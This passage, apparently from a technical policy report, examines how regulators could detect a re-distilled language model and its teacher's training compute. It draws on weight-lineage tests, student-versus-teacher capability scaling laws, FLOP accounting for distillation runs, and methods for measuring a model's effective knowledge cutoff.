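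The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a published Google model with about two billion parameters, from which the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They used $\alpha = 0.25$ with no noise, so the student began as the suppressed model with every weight multiplied by 0.75. It became more resistant to relearning, but scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Other methods offered a similar tradeoff between resistance and accuracy. With more damage to the weights, MMLU accuracy after distillation fell from 49% at $\alpha = 0.25$ to 37% at 0.35 and 25% at 0.6, which is what random guessing would give on four-option questions. The original model scored 55%.

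Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of distillation data. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the size of Gemma's pretraining data, whereas at $\alpha = 0.6$ their small models had needed about 35% of the original data for language and 20% for arithmetic. They expect AI companies, which have their own data and more compute, to get better results. That is plausible, but Lee and colleagues lacked the resources to test it.

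They did not run a weight-lineage test on any of these students. However, their formula makes it possible to estimate how similar a student's weights are to the old ones before distillation begins. If the noise varies about as widely as the old weights and is unrelated to them, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2\beta^2}}.$$

| $\alpha$ | Similarity with weak noise ($\beta = 0.1$) | Similarity with full-strength noise ($\beta = 1$) |
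|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues used weak noise in most of their experiments. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a student made this way starts as mostly a scaled-down copy of the old model, and cosine similarity ignores scale. Distillation would then move the weights further, and each adjustment would change them proportionally more because they are smaller. But Zhu and colleagues could still identify Llemma after 750 billion tokens of further training, so their tests would probably work on many of these students too. A student could relearn Korean almost as slowly as the oracle and still have weights that clearly descend from the bilingual model.

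Weight-lineage tests are useful for checking a developer's claim that a student started from random weights. If a test links the student to an older model, the developer may have to count that model's training compute under the European Commission's guidelines.

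## What the student's capability says about the teacher's training

A freshly initialized student has none of its teacher's weights, but an inspector can still measure how capable it is. Distillation experiments suggest that a student's high capability is only weak evidence that its teacher was very capable and trained with a lot of compute. Teachers trained with very different amounts of compute can produce equally good students, and some students are better than their teachers. An inspector may still find that a model is too capable for the compute its developer declared, which is a good reason to ask how the developer achieved that capability.

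### How the teacher's loss affects the student's

Busbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They used only soft labels. From 697 distillation runs, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a student's cross-entropy loss to within about 1%:

$$L_S = L_T + G\,H,$$

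where

$$H = \bigl(A\,N_S^{-\alpha} + B\,D_S^{-\beta}\bigr)^{\gamma}, \qquad G = L_T^{-c_0}\,\Bigl[1+\Bigl(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\Bigr)^{1/f_1}\Bigr]^{-c_1 f_1}.$$

Here $L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ the teacher's, both measured on real text. Everything added to $L_T$ is the student's shortfall in copying the teacher. The factor $H$ shrinks as the student's parameters $N_S$ and training tokens $D_S$ increase, because larger and longer-trained students copy better. The factor $G$ depends on how $L_T$ compares with $\tilde L_S$, the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. If $L_T$ is much higher than $\tilde L_S$, $G$ is close to zero and the student's loss ends up close to the teacher's. As the teacher improves, $G$ grows and the student falls further behind it. The remaining letters are fitted constants.

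As an example, the table applies the formula to a student with 200 million parameters and 4 billion training tokens, which would reach a loss of about 2.79 by ordinary training. The last column gives an estimate of the least compute needed to produce each teacher, based on the researchers' formula for ordinary training and the common approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Least compute for the teacher (FLOP) |
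|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 2.4 | 2.64 | 9.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 2.1 | 2.56 | 2.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 1.9 | 2.53 | 3.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 1.7 | 2.56 | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

Lowering the teacher's loss from 2.1 to 1.7 takes about 600 times as much compute, yet the student ends with the same loss. Between those two points, the student's loss changes by only 0.03, about the size of the formula's error. The last row is an extrapolation, since Busbridge and colleagues did not train a teacher that good.

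Larger students can reveal more. By the same formula, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on 500 billion tokens would reach a loss of 2.01 if its teacher's loss were 2.0. This matters for re-distillation because the new model may be as large as the old one. However, the inspector would have to know that the student had copied its teacher this closely, which the student's loss alone does not show.

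### Different teachers with the same loss

Even if an inspector could work out the teacher's loss, they could not tell from it how the developer trained the teacher. The formula leaves out the teacher's size and number of training tokens, because both affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Busbridge and colleagues tested this by distilling many different teachers into students of four fixed sizes. For each size, the students' results formed a single smooth curve when plotted against the teacher's loss.

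According to their formula for ordinary training, a 10-billion-parameter teacher trained on 56 billion tokens and a 2-billion-parameter teacher trained on 500 billion tokens would both have a loss of about 2.07. Training would take about 6.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for the small teacher and 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> for the large one, but the two teachers' students should be equally good. A known loss therefore gives at best a minimum for the teacher's compute, and only if the inspector also knows the teacher's data and training methods.

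Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed*, found an exception. They trained 24 teachers and distilled each into a 1.7-billion-parameter student that also learned from the actual next tokens. When distillation had a high weight in training, the student's improvement on text like the training data depended almost entirely on the teacher's loss. On other kinds of text, the teacher's size and training length also mattered. The table compares three teachers with nearly the same perplexity, which rises and falls with loss. The gains are relative to the same student trained without a teacher.

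| Teacher's parameters and training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | Student's gain on similar text | Gain on other text | Gain on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion tokens | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion, 50 billion tokens | 10.3 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| 8.0 billion, 30 billion tokens | 10.0 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Lu and Liu think the smallest of these teachers helped most on other text because it trained longer and so had seen more of the language. An inspector could in principle use such differences to estimate how long a teacher had trained, but would need to train the same student without a teacher, using the developer's data and settings, and then interpret a difference of about two percentage points.

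### Stronger teachers and weaker students

In the first table, the student's loss gets worse again once the teacher's loss falls below about 1.9, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues reproduced it in a simple mathematical model. In the model, the teacher divides a limited total strength among the patterns it learns, and the student can represent only some of those patterns. A better teacher spreads its strength over more patterns, which weakens its signal on the ones the student can learn. In a separate experiment with small networks, they gave a teacher of fixed size more training data and the gap also appeared, so it does not depend on size alone.

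Lu and Liu saw the same effect with language models. Their 8-billion-parameter teacher kept improving as they increased its training from 30 billion to 300 billion tokens, but the student's benchmark gain fell from 4.3% to 2.8%.

The size of the gap also depends on the training method. *SOD* (2026) reports that when a 0.6-billion-parameter student wrote text and a teacher corrected it, the student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. The larger teacher became better once the researchers changed how heavily the student weighted each correction. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found the gap on only some tasks when students were trained on a teacher's written reasoning. An inspector who does not know the training method therefore cannot correct for the gap.

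Students can also be better than their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues observed this when the student was larger than the teacher and trained with enough compute, though with many more tokens the student's loss rose back toward the teacher's. Their formula cannot reproduce these cases because it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher. In Lu and Liu's experiments, even a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the larger student's benchmark scores by 1.3%, although the student would have outscored that teacher without being taught. The student's skill is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the teacher's.

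All this evidence comes from soft-label distillation at fairly small scale. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to apply to hard labels, but they did not test this. Most of their models scored close to chance on MMLU and on a grade-school math test, so the results are weak evidence about advanced reasoning.

### When a model is too capable for its declared compute

An inspector can also compare a model with others whose training compute is known. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They model the relationship between this score $C$ and training compute $F$ as

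$$C = k \ln F + b,$$

where $k$ is about 0.168 and $b$ rises as training methods and data improve. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold per year, with a range from no change to fiftyfold. They left distilled models out of the calculation because the teacher's compute might distort the relationship. An inspector would be looking for exactly that distortion.

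In the earlier example, the teacher took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and the student 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If the student came a year later and scores equally well, it appears to be 12.5 times as efficient as its teacher. A normal year of progress would explain a factor of six, leaving a factor of about two, which would not be suspicious given the wide range of the estimate. If the developer had declared only 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for the student, it would appear 500 times as efficient, and even fiftyfold progress would leave a factor of ten to explain.

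Distillation may not produce gaps that large. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from evidence it describes as patchy, that a company can use another company's model to reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. That saving is about as large as one year of ordinary progress, so the test could easily miss a distilled model.

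Savings can be much larger on a single benchmark. After DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the student scored 83.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. It scored 33.8% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 71.5%. An inspector should therefore use many benchmarks, including tests of factual recall. Epoch AI says OpenAI's distilled "mini" models often do worse on such tests. Strong reasoning and weak recall would fit distillation, but they would also fit a small model trained with particular benchmarks in mind.

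### Other reasons for unusual capability

Better algorithms are one possible explanation, but estimates of their effect vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the improvement at about 1.6 times per year when data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the fall in compute needed to match an existing capability, whatever the cause. An inspector using the higher figure could attribute almost any unexpectedly good result to better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past gains it reconstructs to two changes that help large runs more than small ones, so algorithms are a less convincing explanation when a very small run has surprisingly good results.

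A developer might also have used better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from improvements in data quality. Better data is hard to separate from distillation as an explanation, because developers often improve their data by having another model write it. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, generating text with GPT-4o accounted for about 25% of the pretraining compute budget of Microsoft's phi-4.

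Some models gain capability by reasoning at length before they answer. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which was probably made by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77%, probably with less than 10% more training compute. An inspector can limit how much a model writes and take away its tools, but this would not remove the effect of the reasoning training.

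A developer can also declare its compute honestly and still produce an anomaly, because rules such as the European Commission's let it leave out the teacher's compute. Distillation is common, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that developers increasingly use it to pretrain the best small language models.

For these reasons, an anomaly justifies asking the developer for an explanation but does not show that anyone hid a training run. The developer could name a teacher and provide its training records. If the developer credits better methods instead, an inspector could repeat the declared recipe at a smaller scale to see whether it is as efficient as claimed. The inspector would also have to check where the training data came from, because text written by a powerful model could make an ordinary recipe look exceptional.

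### Models trained from scratch on generated text

Microsoft's phi-1.5 was an early example of such a model. Vintage Data's *Synthetic Pretraining* describes it as the first in its series to train only on synthetic data. It also quotes Microsoft's report that the model, with 1.3 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens, matched models ten times its size on tests of common-sense reasoning. Those models trained on more than ten times as much data, so they used over a hundred times the compute.

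The French company Pleias released two small models and their training data in *SYNTH* (2025). Pleias used other models to turn 50,000 Wikipedia articles into exercises, conversations and worked solutions. It then trained Baguettotron, with 321 million parameters, and Monad, with 56 million, entirely on the resulting text.

Pleias trained each model on fewer than 200 billion tokens and says that models with similar or lower scores needed 10 to 50 times as many. It reports that Baguettotron was the best model of its size on MMLU, grade-school mathematics and HotPotQA, a test of combining facts from several articles. Baguettotron scored above chance on MMLU within two hours of training, while Pleias says that small models trained on web pages need trillions of tokens to do so, if they do it at all. The comparison somewhat favors Pleias, because exercises based on encyclopedia articles resemble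 the questions in these benchmarks. Pleias also left computer code out of the data, so the models are less general than their scores suggest.

Pleias's account also shows that generated text can contain information its generator lacked. The models that wrote the solutions had access to Wikipedia articles and, for some mathematics problems, the correct answers. Pleias then discarded poor results. A student trained on such text could outperform the models that wrote it, so its skill would be an even less reliable guide to theirs.

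The final training runs took less than 1,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, while the whole project, including experiments and text generation, took 20,000. The 20,000 hours presumably exclude the original training of the models that Pleias adapted to write the text.

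## What the second run costs beside the first

Training a student usually takes less compute than training its teacher did, especially if the student is smaller. In the example below, the second run uses 9% or 27% as much compute as the first. However, students trained with so little compute tend to be weaker than their teachers, and a developer who wants a new model as good as the old one may need as much compute as the first run used. Other methods use less compute and keep most of the old model's quality, but they reuse its weights, and inspectors can test for that reuse.

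### How to count the compute

Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust every weight costs about twice as much as running the model. Distillation adds the cost of running the teacher and, if there is no teacher yet, of training one. With these approximations, Busbridge and colleagues' formula for the total compute becomes

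$$C \approx \underbrace{6N_SD_S}_{\text{student training}} + \underbrace{2N_TD_S}_{\text{teacher inference}} + \underbrace{6N_TD_T}_{\text{teacher training}}.$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the numbers of tokens each trains on. Teacher inference means running the teacher on the student's training text to get the teacher's probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact figure than two FLOP per parameter, but the difference matters mainly for small models that process long passages. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) uses the same factors of 2 and 6. It counts a token twice if the student trains on it twice, and it counts only the active parameters for teachers that use only some of their parameters on each token.

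Suppose a developer trained a 100-billion-parameter teacher on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and then distills it into a student using 2 trillion tokens. Busbridge and colleagues distinguish four cases, which differ in how much of the teacher's compute they include. Each percentage is a case's total compute relative to the teacher's original training run.

| Case | Costs included | Student with 100 billion parameters | Student with 10 billion parameters |
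|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Student training | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> (20%) | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> (2%) |
| Teacher inference | Student training, teacher inference | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> (27%) | 5.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> (9%) |
| Teacher pretraining | Student training, teacher training | 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> (120%) | 6.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> (102%) |
| Teacher pretraining and inference | All three | 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> (127%) | 6.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> (109%) |

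The best case applies if the developer already has the teacher's probabilities on file, or divides the compute needed to produce them among many students. A company that re-distills its own finished model will normally be in the "teacher inference" case, because it has already trained the teacher but must still run it. The bottom row is the total for an inspector who wants the training history in the wide sense.

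Running the teacher costs 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in this example, whatever the student's size. That is a quarter of the bill for the large student and more than three quarters for the small one. In general, the second run costs this fraction of the first:

$$\frac{D_S}{D_T}\left(\frac{N_S}{N_T}+\frac{1}{3}\right).$$

If the student and teacher are the same size, the fraction is $\frac{4}{3} \cdot D_S/D_T$. The second run then takes more compute than the first if the student trains on more than 75% as many tokens as the teacher did, which is 7.5 trillion tokens in the example.

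This is only accounting. It does not show that a student can match its teacher after 2 trillion tokens.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

A developer who wants a new model could also train it on real text in the ordinary way. Busbridge and colleagues compared this with distillation at equal compute. They found that distillation gives a lower loss only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the compute budget stays below a limit that grows with the student's size. Above that limit, ordinary training does as well or better. Ordinary training is also the better choice if the budget has to cover the teacher's training, although the difference almost disappears at very large budgets.

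They explain that distillation changes how a student learns but not what a model of its size can represent. With unlimited text, ordinary training would reach the best possible result for that size. A distilled student would match it only with an ideally chosen teacher, because otherwise it copies the teacher's mistakes or cannot follow its predictions. Lu and Liu found that for about 2 to 4% of tokens, the right answer was among an ordinary model's ten most likely predictions but not among the teacher's, and distillation made the student much worse on these tokens. They also found that students that relied more heavily on the teacher learned faster at first, even when they finished with a higher loss.

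Distillation can save a lot of compute before its advantage disappears. Busbridge and colleagues estimate that it brings a 10-billion-parameter student to a loss of 2.2 with about half the compute of ordinary training, and a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4 with about three quarters. They say these figures apply when all the compute is counted, including the teacher's, but this contradicts their finding that ordinary training always takes less compute in that case. The figures make more sense for a teacher that already exists.

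Some studies count training steps instead of compute, which makes distillation look more efficient than it is. In *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), the student and teacher both had the design of GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model. The student reached each target loss in fewer steps than ordinary training needed, especially on text that was hard to predict. But running a teacher of the same size adds a third to the compute for each step, so distillation saves compute only if it cuts the number of steps by more than a quarter.

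### Whether a short run can match the teacher

Lu and Liu's experiments include a close parallel to the worked example. The teacher described earlier, with 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, had a perplexity of 10.2. A student of the same size, trained on only 50 billion tokens, a sixth as many, reached 12.2 without a teacher and about 11.8 with distillation. Distillation therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap to the teacher. On benchmarks it closed roughly half, so a developer who cares mainly about test scores might be satisfied with a shorter run.

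Busbridge and colleagues' formula for a student's loss gives a similar result. In one example, the teacher has 7 billion parameters, was trained on 500 billion tokens, and has a loss of 1.943. A student of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens would reach 2.016 with distillation and 2.045 without it, so distillation would close a little over a quarter of the gap to the teacher. Ordinary training would need about 146 billion tokens to reach 2.016. Including the compute used to run the teacher, distillation would save less than 10%, and the formula is not precise enough to confirm a saving that small.

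In a longer run, where Lu and Liu trained both the teacher and the student on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter student did slightly better than the same model trained without a teacher. By the formula, such a run takes 133% as much compute as the teacher's training. A developer may therefore have to choose between a second run that uses little compute and one that fully preserves the model's quality. These models are small, and nobody has published the same comparison at the scale of the worked example.

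### What developers have disclosed

The most complete cost figures come from *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze et al., 2026). The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens by Apertus, a Swiss project that publishes its training data and methods. The researchers used 1.7 trillion tokens to pretrain three students with about 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Running the teacher once and training all three students took about 12% of the teacher's training compute. With only the largest student, the total would have been about 9%, as the formula above predicts.

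That student averaged 61.5% on six benchmarks, compared with the teacher's 65.0%. After both were trained further to follow instructions, the gap was larger on a different set of tests, where the student scored 47.3% and the teacher 53.4%. The students' text also came from the last and most carefully filtered part of the teacher's training data, an advantage that their token count does not reflect.

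Panferov and colleagues ran the teacher in advance and saved its 256 highest probabilities for every token. Even after compression, the files took up about 1.5 petabytes. Such files would be strong evidence of distillation if inspectors found them, but a developer can avoid storing them by running the teacher during the student's training.

Google used far more text. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it pretrained all the models in that family by distillation:

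| Student's parameters | Training tokens | Student training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 4 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 12 billion | 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The last column uses the six-FLOP rule and excludes the teacher's compute. If the largest student's teacher had 100 billion active parameters, running it over 14 trillion tokens would have taken another 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than the student's own training. Google trained on 14 trillion tokens even though it had a teacher, which suggests that a company aiming for the best student would not stop at 2 trillion.

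### Why generating text takes longer than scoring it

The figures so far are for soft labels, where the teacher only scores existing text. With hard labels, the teacher has to generate the text, which takes about the same number of operations per token but much more computing time.

When a model scores a passage, the chip can process all the tokens together, so it fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens. When a model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip must fetch every weight again for each new token. A 100-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 200 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second but can read only about 3.35 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second from memory. At those speeds, fetching the weights takes about 60 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one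 token takes about 0.2 milliseconds. A model this large needs several chips, which shortens both times without changing the ratio.

Developers recover much of the lost time by having the model generate hundreds of passages in parallel, so that each fetched weight is used for all of them. The gain is limited because the chips must also store and reread the model's cached intermediate results for every passage.

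Pleias spent 10,804 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on generating text and 4,936 on training models for its SYNTH project, according to its later account, *It's All Training* (2026). The final collection of almost 80 billion tokens took 6,145 hours on H100 chips. At that rate, 2 trillion tokens would take about 150,000 hours. Pleias adapted a 12-billion-parameter model to write its questions. If its other generators were about as large, a 100-billion-parameter teacher would probably need over a million hours for the 2 trillion tokens.

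A developer can also buy text from someone else's model. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports that the AI company Groq charged $0.29 per million tokens read and $0.59 per million written for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Prices depend on more than hardware, but the difference is consistent with writing taking longer than reading. Judging about 105,000 pairs of answers with the model cost the researchers $1,068. At $0.59 per million, 2 trillion written tokens would cost about $1.2 million. If a leading closed model charged $10 per million, they would cost $20 million. Neither figure includes the cost of training the student.

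### Cheaper methods keep old weights

Most distillation in the news takes far less compute than this. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* explains that developers use it mainly in post-training, the stage after pretraining. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers described earlier fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on 10,750 examples. If each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Even OpenThoughts, a public collection of 1.2 million examples, would contain only about 6 billion tokens at that length.

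Fine-tuning is this cheap because someone else has already paid for the pretraining, and the pretrained weights remain in the result.

Pruning is a middle option in which the developer deletes parts of a large model to make a smaller one, then repairs the damage with more training, often using the original as the teacher. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral made its Ministral 3 models this way from Mistral Small 3.1, using significantly less compute than training each from scratch would have taken.

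Two experiments give an idea of how much the inherited weights are worth. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimQwen*, gave smaller versions of one of Alibaba's models the same training budget from different starting points:

| Starting weights | Training | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Distillation and real text | 61.7% |
| Pruned from the teacher | Real text only | 70.0% |
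| Pruned from the teacher | Distillation and real text | 73.5% |
| Original teacher | None added | 82.7% |

Inherited weights helped more than a teacher did. The pruned model without a teacher scored eight points higher than the distilled model that started from random weights. In *Small LLMs* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama-3.1-8B was 19.5 points ahead of one trained from scratch after 10 billion training tokens each, and still about 13 points ahead after 30 billion.

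*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a model that Nvidia had pruned from Llama 3.1 and distilled on about 94 billion tokens, and found that it had not recovered the original's reasoning performance.

Someone trying to hide a model's origin would have to give up the savings from reusing its weights. A student that starts from random weights has nothing for a weight-lineage test to match, but it must learn everything again. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the strongest versions that started from partly damaged copies of the old weights still took 60 to 80% of the compute of full retraining.

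### What the cost means for concealment

Real training records help to turn these FLOP figures into clusters of chips. According to *Apertus* (2025), training the project's 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly more than the teacher in the worked example. The developers estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, each drawing 560 watts. If other runs worked at the same efficiency, they would need the following resources:

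| Run | FLOP | Chips needed for 90 days | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3,600 | 2.0 megawatts |
| 100-billion-parameter student, 2 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 970 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 10-billion-parameter student, 2 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 320 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 100-billion-parameter student, 10 trillion tokens | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4,900 | 2.7 megawatts |

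The two short runs would be hard to notice from outside. A site that draws half a megawatt does not stand out, and in a large data center the run would be a small part of the total load. An accurate inventory of chips and their use would still show 320 advanced chips working for three months. A run with hard labels would be easier to find, because generating the text could double the computing time or more.

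The short runs could also stay below a compute threshold that the original run had crossed. At 27% of the teacher's compute, the second run would exceed the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold only if the teacher had used more than about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. At 9%, the teacher could have used over 10<sup>26</sup> and the second run would still fall below the threshold. A student of the same size trained on as many tokens as its teacher would use more compute than the original run, so it would cross the threshold too. A re-distillation is therefore most likely to stay below a threshold if it makes the model smaller or accepts some loss of quality.

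Cost is unlikely to stop a company that can afford a frontier model from re-distilling it, but good compute records could still reveal something about the teacher. If the developer ran the teacher during the student's training, the run used more compute than the student's size and token count would require. Dividing the excess by $2D_S$ gives the teacher's number of active parameters. In the worked example, the excess is 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which correctly gives 100 billion. For the 10-billion-parameter student, the run takes more than four times the expected compute, which would be hard to miss. For the larger student, the excess is only a third, and an inspector could mistake it for inefficient use of the chips. The calculation cannot recover the teacher's training compute, because running a 100-billion-parameter model takes the same compute whether its developer trained it on 1 trillion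 tokens or 10 trillion.

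## Dating a student's knowledge back to its teacher's training data

A language model cannot know about unpredictable events after its training data ends, so an inspector can use its knowledge to estimate the age of that data. A student's knowledge may stop where its teacher's did. If a developer trained a student in 2026 on text written by a teacher whose data ended in 2024, the student should know little about 2025. Such a gap would be a reason to suspect a teacher, but not strong evidence, because ordinary training often produces a similar gap.

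### Reported and effective cutoffs

Developers often give a reported cutoff, the date when they stopped gathering training data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that this date can be years away from a model's effective cutoff. They define the effective cutoff separately for each source of text, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model fits best.

Their method relies on the fact that Wikipedia articles change. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and took four steps with each model:

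1. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Like loss, it is low for text that the model predicts well.
2. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and average the rest.
3. Rescale the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, so that different models are comparable.
4. Take the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

The method worked well for three groups of models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Their perplexity was lowest for March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama, a later model, trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its perplexity was lowest for mid-2019.

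Cheng and colleagues searched several models' training data for copies of the articles and found two causes of such errors. First, deduplication software, which is meant to remove repeated text, misses copies with small differences, such as extra spaces. The developers of the Falcon models excluded Wikipedia's own site from one dataset, but copies of its articles on other sites remained. Second, new crawls of the web contain many old pages. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data was from before 2023.

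News articles are less vulnerable to this problem because they rarely have many versions. When Cheng and colleagues tested the Pile models on New York Times articles, perplexity rose for articles from early 2020, as it should. They could not test newer models this way because Common Crawl, the web archive they used, had stopped collecting the newspaper.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared the Wikipedia method with one based on grammar. They gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" and found the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than a past one. Across 13 models that had only been through pretraining, this year was off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method.

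### Breaks in knowledge of dated events

Both of these methods need the model's probabilities, but the test that Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMLagBench* needs only its answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a model draft questions about them, and kept 1,713 questions that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. One question was who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The model that drafted the questions also scores each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its scores agreed well with two human raters' scores.

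An algorithm called PELT then looks for dates at which the average score changes. In a common form, it chooses the breaks that minimize

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{i \in \text{segment } j}(s_i-\bar s_j)^2 + \beta K,$$

where $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar s_j$ is the average within a segment, $K$ is the number of breaks, and $\beta$ is a penalty that discourages unnecessary ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, the test found three segments with average scores of 1.25, 0.93 and 0.05. The table compares the measured breaks with two other dates for some of the 35 models.

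| Model | Developer's date | Model's own statement | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
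| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Some models refuse to answer questions about events after a certain date, even when they might know the answer. Pęzik and colleagues therefore count refusals separately. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about events after its last break.

The result also depends on the subject of the questions. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, two years before its last break in the news test. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) asked models repeatedly about past market movements and measured cutoffs up to eight months before the developers' dates. A measured cutoff can also be later than the developer's date. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *Re-Search* (2026)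 lists a measured cutoff of July 2025 and a date of about May 2025 from DeepSeek's summary of its training data.

### What distillation should do to the date

No published experiment appears to have compared the effective cutoffs of a teacher and a student that started from random weights. The predictions below are derived from the loss functions given earlier.

Suppose the teacher's training data ended in December 2024, and a football club changed its manager in June 2025. When asked for the manager's name, the teacher assigns a probability of 60% to the old manager and 5% to the new one, who was a coach at the club when the data ended.

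If the student trains only on text written by the teacher, that text will mostly contain the old manager's name. The student's knowledge should stop at the teacher's cutoff, or somewhat earlier if the teacher knew little about the last few months before it and seldom wrote about them. The student may learn about later events if the teacher is given newer documents to write from, as Pleias's models were given Wikipedia articles.

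The second case is soft-label distillation on real text that runs to December 2025. The student now reads articles that name the new manager, but the training target is still the teacher's prediction. Let $z_a$ be the student's raw score for token $a$ before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The training signal for that score is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{soft}}}{\partial z_a} = q(a) - p(a),$$

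where $q$ is the student's probability and $p$ the teacher's. The word that actually comes next in the article does not appear in this expression. It matters only as context for later predictions. Once an article has named the new manager, the teacher will expect the name again, and the student learns to do the same. Without the article, the student should give the teacher's guess, so its knowledge should again stop in December 2024.

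In the third case, the developer adds the ordinary pretraining loss on the newer text, with weight $\lambda$:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{soft}}.$$

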